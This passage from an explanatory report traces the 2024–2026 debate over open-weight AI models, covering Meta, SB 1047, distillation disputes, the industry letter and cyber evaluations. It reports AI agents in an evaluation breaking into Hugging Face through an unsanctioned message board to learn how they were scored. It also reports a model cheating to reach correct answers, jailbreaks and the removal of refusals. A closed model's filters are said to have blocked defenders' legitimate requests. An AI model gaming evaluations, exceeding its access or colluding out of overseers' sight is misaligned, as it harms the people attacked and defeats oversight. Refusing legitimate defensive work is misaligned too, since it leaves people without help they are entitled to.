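One commenter found Meta's self-interest reassuring, and would have expected the company to "course correct very soon" if releasing weights didn't suit its business. This was a good defense of Meta's sincerity in 2024, but it also implied that the releases would stop if they no longer suited the business.

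### Misuse and regulatory capture

The same discussion contained some of the sharpest disagreement about safety. One commenter wanted companies to release small models and watch how people abused them, because nobody could predict every abuse and it was better to learn from slightly unsafe models than from very unsafe ones. This is a sensible argument for releasing weak models, but it doesn't establish when companies should stop releasing stronger ones.

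Several others saw proposals for regulation as attempted regulatory capture by OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. One dissenter accepted that Altman was probably not acting in good faith, but said people were using this to dismiss researchers who had quit their jobs to warn about AI and had no company to protect. The dissenter also thought the accusation was very convenient for Meta, which could avoid scrutiny by calling all safety concerns a conspiracy by its rivals.

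This dissenter wanted to pause work on more capable AI until researchers had proven ways to make it safe. An opponent answered that a pause would require governments to track computer sales around the world, and might make it a crime to give a friend a computer with a graphics card. Neither persuaded the other. The dissenter was mainly worried about future systems, while many of the replies were about the models people already had.

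Lee and colleagues found that members of r/LocalLLaMA saw little risk in letting people fine-tune models freely. Members thought bad actors would exist whether or not models were available. That is true, but a model could still make those people more effective.

### SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 calculations. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage, and to be able to shut their models down.

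Critics on r/LocalLLaMA called the shutdown rule a "kill switch" and said it was incompatible with open release, since a developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer. Some members thought companies could get ahead of such laws by releasing weights, because "enforcement becomes pointless" once people have copies. Others predicted that restrictions would push people from well-known sites to torrents, where they would be more likely to download something malicious. Y Combinator, which owns Hacker News, organized startup founders against the bill.

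Supporters replied that the amended bill required developers to shut down only the copies they controlled. Anyone else who used enough computing power and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune an open model would become responsible for the new version.

The bill would not have covered the largest Llama 3.1 model either. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each fragment of text. Meta trained the model's 405 billion weights on about 15.6 trillion fragments, which required about 3.8 × 10^25 calculations, well under half of the bill's threshold.

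Supporters of SB 1047 were right that it would not have ended open releases as they existed in 2024. Opponents had more reason to worry about later models. A company planning to release a larger model would have had to consider what others might do after removing its safeguards, and its lawyers might have advised against the release. Most supporters would have considered that a success if the model could help someone cause mass deaths. Opponents feared that companies would also hold back harmless models, because nobody could be sure in advance which ones were dangerous.

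The politics of SB 1047 did not fit the theory of regulatory capture very well. One commenter in the Llama 3.1 thread had written that Altman wanted governments "to build him a moat", but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill. OpenAI said it preferred federal rules, which could still have favored the company. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it covered only the largest models when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. That argument would support regulating a larger number of open models.

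### DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that wrote out its reasoning before answering. It roughly matched o1, OpenAI's best publicly available reasoning model, on several mathematics and programming tests. R1 was a mixture of experts with 671 billion weights, of which it used 37 billion at a time. Its license allowed people to train other models on its output, which the Llama 2 license had prohibited. DeepSeek itself used R1's answers to fine-tune smaller models from Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba, some of which could run on a laptop. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models.

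R1 also avoided subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. In February the American company Perplexity published a version fine-tuned to discuss them. Supporters of open weights could cite this as a clear benefit, although the same technique also removes a model's refusal to help with a weapon.

That August, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger model had 117 billion weights and fit on a single 80-gigabyte graphics card, while the smaller could run in 16 gigabytes of memory. Both came with the Apache 2.0 license.

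OpenAI had also tried to measure what a malicious user could do with the larger model. Its researchers fine-tuned a copy to stop refusing requests and trained it further on biology and hacking tasks. They found it still did worse than o3, one of the company's closed models, and did not reach the level OpenAI classed as high risk. In biology, it might slightly exceed existing open models.

This was a much better test than asking an unmodified model a few dangerous questions, because it accounted for the fine-tuning that criminals could attempt. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and it compared that product with open models other companies had already released, so each strong Chinese model made the next American one look less risky by this measure.

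### From Llama to Muse

Meta's position had meanwhile become less clear. In April 2025 it released two Llama 4 models, both mixtures of experts. The smaller had 109 billion weights. Stored at four bits each, they fit on one data-center graphics card but not on the cards in most home computers. Meta also announced a much larger version but did not release it.

In July 2025, a year after his letter, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Nolan (2025) took this as a sign that the company might be preparing to scale back its open releases. Meta then moved from Llama to a new model family called Muse, and did not release the weights of its main model, Muse Spark.

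Meta changed direction again on August 10, 2026, when it released Muse Glimmer, a group of open-weight models small enough to run on a laptop. Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* that Meta had trained them by distillation from Muse Spark and said it would also release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. In a 6,500-word essay published the same day, Zuckerberg again argued against letting a few companies control powerful AI. He also opposed restricting foreign open models, a proposal by then under consideration in Washington, and wanted the government to make it easier for American ones to compete.

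Nolan suggested that Meta might be trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. If so, the commenters who had attributed Meta's openness to its business interests were largely right, although they did not predict that those interests would change twice in two years.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause on advanced AI, objected to Meta's larger plan. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted him asking what made Meta think that "they — or anyone" could control something so much smarter than people. His criticism also applies to closed superintelligence, and a model that runs on a laptop is far less capable than what he feared. But Zuckerberg had defended both the release of small models and the wide distribution of superintelligence in the same essay, and evidence that releasing small models is safe does little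 to show that distributing superintelligence would be.

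## The 2026 dispute over restricting open-weight models

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude, that is, training their own models on its answers. It said the companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's terms forbid distillation, and the company warned that a distilled model could have Claude's abilities without its safeguards.

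Several Hacker News commenters called the complaint hypocritical, since AI companies had trained their own models on text from the web without asking. One user replied that the issue was capabilities, not rights. Another asked how copying a model that refuses harmful requests could produce one that doesn't. This can happen because the lab copying the model chooses the questions. If it collects only Claude's solutions to programming problems, its model gets better at programming without learning what Claude would have refused.

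Other commenters had practical objections. Anthropic said it was developing ways to make Claude's output less useful for distillation, and one customer who often asked Claude to reason out loud expected this to make its answers worse. Another thought that rivals could buy records of ordinary use from real customers and that Anthropic could never detect this. In June, according to the technology blogger Gupta, Anthropic told a Senate committee that Alibaba's Qwen lab had conducted 28.8 million exchanges in 44 days through roughly 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges per day, which would not look odd for a busy programmer.

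### Kimi K3 and the industry letter

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and released its 2.8 trillion weights on July 27. Even at four bits each, the weights would take up 1.4 terabytes, about seven times as much as the largest Llama 3.1. Very few people could run the model at home, but hosting companies could. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) described K3 as approaching the best American models at a fraction of the cost.

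American officials were already discussing restrictions. Reports of a revived push to ban Chinese models emerged about July 20, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that the United States had no detailed safety standards for its own models. The administration also considered sanctions against labs it accused of distillation.

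On Hacker News, one commenter argued that a rule against Chinese models alone could not work, because anyone can fine-tune a model and release it under a new name. That might defeat a ban at a small company that didn't ask questions, but a bank's lawyers would want to know where the model came from. Another commenter thought sanctions could work almost worldwide, since foreign companies that deal with American ones would avoid a sanctioned lab.

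On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than twenty other companies published an open letter against restrictions. Y Combinator was among the first to sign, according to Park's *25 Tech Giants Defend Open-Weight AI. The Two Biggest Didn't Show*. OpenAI and Google joined within days. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) put the total at 235 companies.

Microsoft's signed statement *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) admitted that nobody can control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". It also defended distillation as a normal technique and asked the government to address unlawful copying through narrower rules.

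Y Combinator owns Hacker News, so by signing the letter it took a side in an argument among the forum's users. It had an interest in doing so, because many of the startups it funds need cheap models. Critics of the letter still posted on the site. One wrote that most Americans did not want advanced AI to be more widely available. Another sorted the signatories by what they stood to gain: some sold or rented out hardware, some made open models, and others wanted cheap models for their own software.

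Fortune (2026) also questioned whether the support was genuine. OpenAI had been warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models that same week. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), the researcher Yoav Artzi complained that self-interest on all sides was keeping the debate shallow.

### Amodei's statement

Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) identified Anthropic as the only leading AI lab that declined to sign. On July 27 Anthropic published a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

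Amodei mainly feared that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression, which it could do without publishing the weights. His secondary fear was that people would use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thought open weights might make such attacks more likely, but that stopping American businesses from using them would not help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

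He asked for three other measures:

- tighter controls on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, along with action against smuggling
- a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which he said could bring Chinese labs to within a few months of American ones
- mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

The tests matter most for open-weight models, but Amodei did not say what should happen to one that failed. Its developer could not fix the problem with filters or restrictions on who may use it, so a failed test could amount to a ban on releasing that model.

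### adahn and marcus_holmes

In a July exchange on Hacker News, a user called adahn listed the main safety arguments for closed weights: companies can monitor use, keep safeguards in place and withdraw a dangerous model. adahn added that regulators need to oversee only a few companies, and that a closed model that causes harm on its own is easier to contain.

marcus_holmes answered that the owners of closed models could do anything that bad people could do with open ones, and that the public had no defense against this. In his view the owners had shown repeatedly that they cared only about profit and control, and would lie about it. With open weights, he wrote, "we know the danger and can do something about it".

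adahn replied to each point. The owners are a much smaller group, in a limited number of countries, and it is easier to keep a few organizations in check than hundreds of thousands or millions of users. The public does have a defense, namely regulation and oversight, which all developed countries apply to technologies that endanger people. And open weights improve knowledge of the danger in some ways but worsen it in others, because having a copy gives "no insight into how and where" others are modifying and using theirs.

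marcus_holmes did not think the US government was capable of such oversight, and mentioned places in America where people can't drink the tap water. Another user, no-name-here, asked whether he therefore wanted stronger regulation. He said no. He trusted neither companies to build things for everyone's benefit nor the government to regulate them, and wanted developers to open-source "the whole stack" so that people could see for themselves.

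adahn had the better argument about criminals. Publishing a model does nothing to stop a fraudster from using it, and marcus_holmes never suggested what would. He was more convincing about the owners. A handful of companies may be easier to supervise than a million users, but each can do much more damage, and someone has to actually supervise them.

Anthropic's own records contain evidence for both positions. In July the company disclosed three incidents from its cybersecurity evaluations, which it had found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August it found a fourth, dating from January, that the scan had missed, and then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Anthropic had overlooked an incident for months even though it could see everything its model did. But it could still go back and search the transcripts, which a developer can't do when its model runs on someone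 else's computer.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Before the letter, commenters had already accused Anthropic of wanting rules to protect its business. In June Amodei had proposed mandatory outside testing for models above a certain threshold of computing power. In yjp20's thread *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), slopinthebag called this a predictable attempt by the leading company to use the state against its competitors. Someone asked how the requirement would keep anyone out, since a lab that could afford that much computing could surely afford a test. Others replied that training may get cheaper, that tests could stop a rival from releasing weights, and that Anthropic might help design the tests to suit its own models.

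The point about releasing weights is the strongest of these, but it doesn't show bad faith. The same test would be harder for an open-weight model to pass partly because its developer has fewer ways to prevent misuse.

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, made a similar accusation in July. Amodei conceded that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal". Nobody can check what his goal was, but his public opposition to a measure that would have helped his company is better evidence of it than his own statement.

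Amodei's other proposals would also help Anthropic. In *Anthropic's position on open-weights models (2026)*, dsebastien noted that each would leave less room for open models. According to dsebastien, the main argument in the Hacker News thread about the statement was that Anthropic's advantage came from privileged access to chips, so export controls were simply good for its business. Several commenters also said that people outside the United States describe American power much as Amodei described China's.

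Those commenters were responding to what Amodei had asked for, so their criticism was more useful than the claim that he wanted a ban. But it doesn't establish his motives, because someone who sincerely feared Chinese military AI would ask for the same controls. On July 28 he also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter in which 1,324 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to help develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. Such a slowdown would also affect Anthropic.

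### How far behind are open models?

Both sides needed to know how soon open-weight models would gain abilities that only closed models had. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, compared the hacking skills of open-weight and closed models. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged in difficulty from suitable for a technically minded beginner to requiring an expert with over ten years' experience. It then matched each open-weight model with a closed model that had a similar success rate and compared their release dates.

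| Open-weight model | Similar closed model | Gap | Cost per task, open | Cost per task, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | $6.12 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $0.28 | $12.50 |

The costs are for tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, at the developers' advertised prices.

AISI also ran the models in simulated computer networks, including one with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Across both kinds of test, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

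These simulations had no active defenders, so they don't show how often real attacks would succeed. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, though criminals might. The average is also a poor guide to any particular model. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Kimi K3 completed none of 41 tasks in a joint American and British test, while the best closed models averaged 20. The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible reason. If closed models refuse most hacking requests, a lab that trains its own model on their answers will collect few examples of hacking.

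A gap of a few months is useful if defenders use it well. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and gave it only to selected organizations. Those organizations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The vulnerabilities still had to be fixed, though, and small organizations often take a long time to install updates.

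### GLM-5.3

Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for about two weeks while selected security partners tested it. Baptista and Chen reported that this was a first for a Chinese lab. Z.ai then released all 320 billion weights under a permissive license. It argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not just to the organizations that a closed lab selects.

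On September 29, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) published Anthropic's own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks without human help. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked against the safeguarded Claude models. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model built 50 working attacks in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release had significantly increased what malicious people could do, but acknowledged that it could also help defenders.

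Anthropic was testing a competitor's model, but others also found it highly capable. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the security company Irregular saw the model succeed in multistage attacks and sometimes break its instructions.

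The figures on safeguards matter less than they might seem to. As CAISI had written about GLM-5.2, people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist clever prompts. Better safeguards would mainly have stopped people without the skill or patience to get around them.

On October 6, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. He thought this weakened the case for banning open models. It counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is not long, and investigators of a break-in often can't tell whether the attacker used a model, or which one.

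### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious AI attack of the summer came from a closed lab, OpenAI. In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, its agents broke into Hugging Face, the site where many developers publish open-weight models. The evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack. The attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the evaluation was scored.

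Hugging Face used open-weight models in its defense. One Hacker News commenter said it had needed them because a closed model's safeguards blocked requests for help with the investigation. Defenders' requests often look like attackers' requests, since someone studying malicious code has to ask what it does, and a model with strict filters may fail to distinguish the two. This case is good evidence for the letter's claim that defenders need models they control.

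Supporters of closed weights could cite the same incident. Another commenter expected similar abilities to be widely available within about a year and wrote, "We aren't ready for this." The agents behind the attack also had an identifiable owner, so METR could investigate their behavior and California could sue OpenAI, which it did in November, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). If criminals had run the same agents from downloaded weights, there might have been nobody to investigate or sue.

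Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis and blogs as antirez, used the break-in to argue that Amodei was worried about the wrong thing. He thought AI could be very dangerous, but expected the first serious accident to happen inside a leading lab while its staff were testing a new model. Open models are released later, after testing and after similar closed models have been on sale for some time. A closed model is also only a few terabytes of data, so one person with access could leak it.

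Sanfilippo was probably right about accidents, because the newest and least understood models are in the labs. His argument is weaker for misuse. A closed model might leak to criminals, but an open release certainly makes a model available to them. During the months when a similar model was on sale, its owner could watch for abuse.

Sanfilippo and Amodei agreed more about remedies than the tone of their exchange suggested. Sanfilippo wanted an international safety organization because he thought no company should decide alone whether its model is safe, and Amodei wanted mandatory tests that would eventually include China. Both thought developers might make open models safer by limiting what the models learn about dangerous subjects. They disagreed about China. Sanfilippo expected its progress to continue whatever the United States did about chips, and he did not see why a Chinese lead would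 be more dangerous than an American one.

### Biology and the case for waiting

Amodei's strongest objection to the industry letter concerned biology. The signatories assumed that giving everyone capable models would help defenders keep up with attackers. He feared that AI might let an attacker produce a dangerous virus quickly, while making and distributing a vaccine would take years even in the best case.

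The best experimental evidence so far is somewhat reassuring about older models. Hong and colleagues, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), randomly assigned 153 novices to do biology tasks in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

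So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, and the researchers estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range from some harm to more than a twofold improvement. The novices also used weaker models than people can now download. CAISI (2026) rated the overall abilities of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, as similar to those of GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025.

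In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten in August, the blogger Scott Alexander shared many of the safety worries but opposed campaigning for a ban. He thought governments hate preparing for disasters but react strongly once one has begun, so people who worry about AI should demand early action only where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late. He thought this applied to a takeover by a superintelligent AI, because it would hide its intentions until it was ready.

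He did not put hacking there, because he expected that if criminals used open models to cause billions of dollars in damage, the government would ban the models long before the internet collapsed. He applied the same reasoning to biological attacks. Most past attempts killed nobody, and AI would make attackers twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would probably give warning of larger ones. He acknowledged that because attacks are rare and AI progress is fast, there might be no small attack before a large one.

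A ban after the first attack would also not recall the model the attacker used, so waiting for an attack works only if that model can do limited harm and the ban arrives before a much more dangerous model does. Shawn Presser's 2023 remark that "we're not there yet" had the same weakness, which is more serious now that the strongest open models come from companies outside American jurisdiction. Alexander's political argument is better. The letter had many determined supporters, and opponents might have used up their influence on a fight they would lose.

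He also sympathized with the other side. If AI becomes central to the economy, he wrote, open weights could determine whether people live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". He found Amodei's statement ambiguous, because it endorsed only open models without dangerous capabilities, and the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

### Policy by December 2026

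The broad ban that the letter's signatories feared did not come that autumn. On November 20 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap and worked well. One of their examples was DoorDash, which had signed the July letter. The chairs recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models instead, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026).

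Mandatory testing made less progress. In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Safety advocates complained that this was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Their complaint counts against the theory that Anthropic wanted the strictest rules it could get, though a company can also benefit from weak rules it wrote itself.

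Chip controls advanced furthest. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). Chinese labs had been using overseas data centers to get around earlier limits. The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), cited unnamed sources saying that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it completely lost access to those data centers. In early December Congress was considering stricter controls in its annual defense bill. These controls could delay a successor to Kimi K3 but would not affect existing copies of K3.
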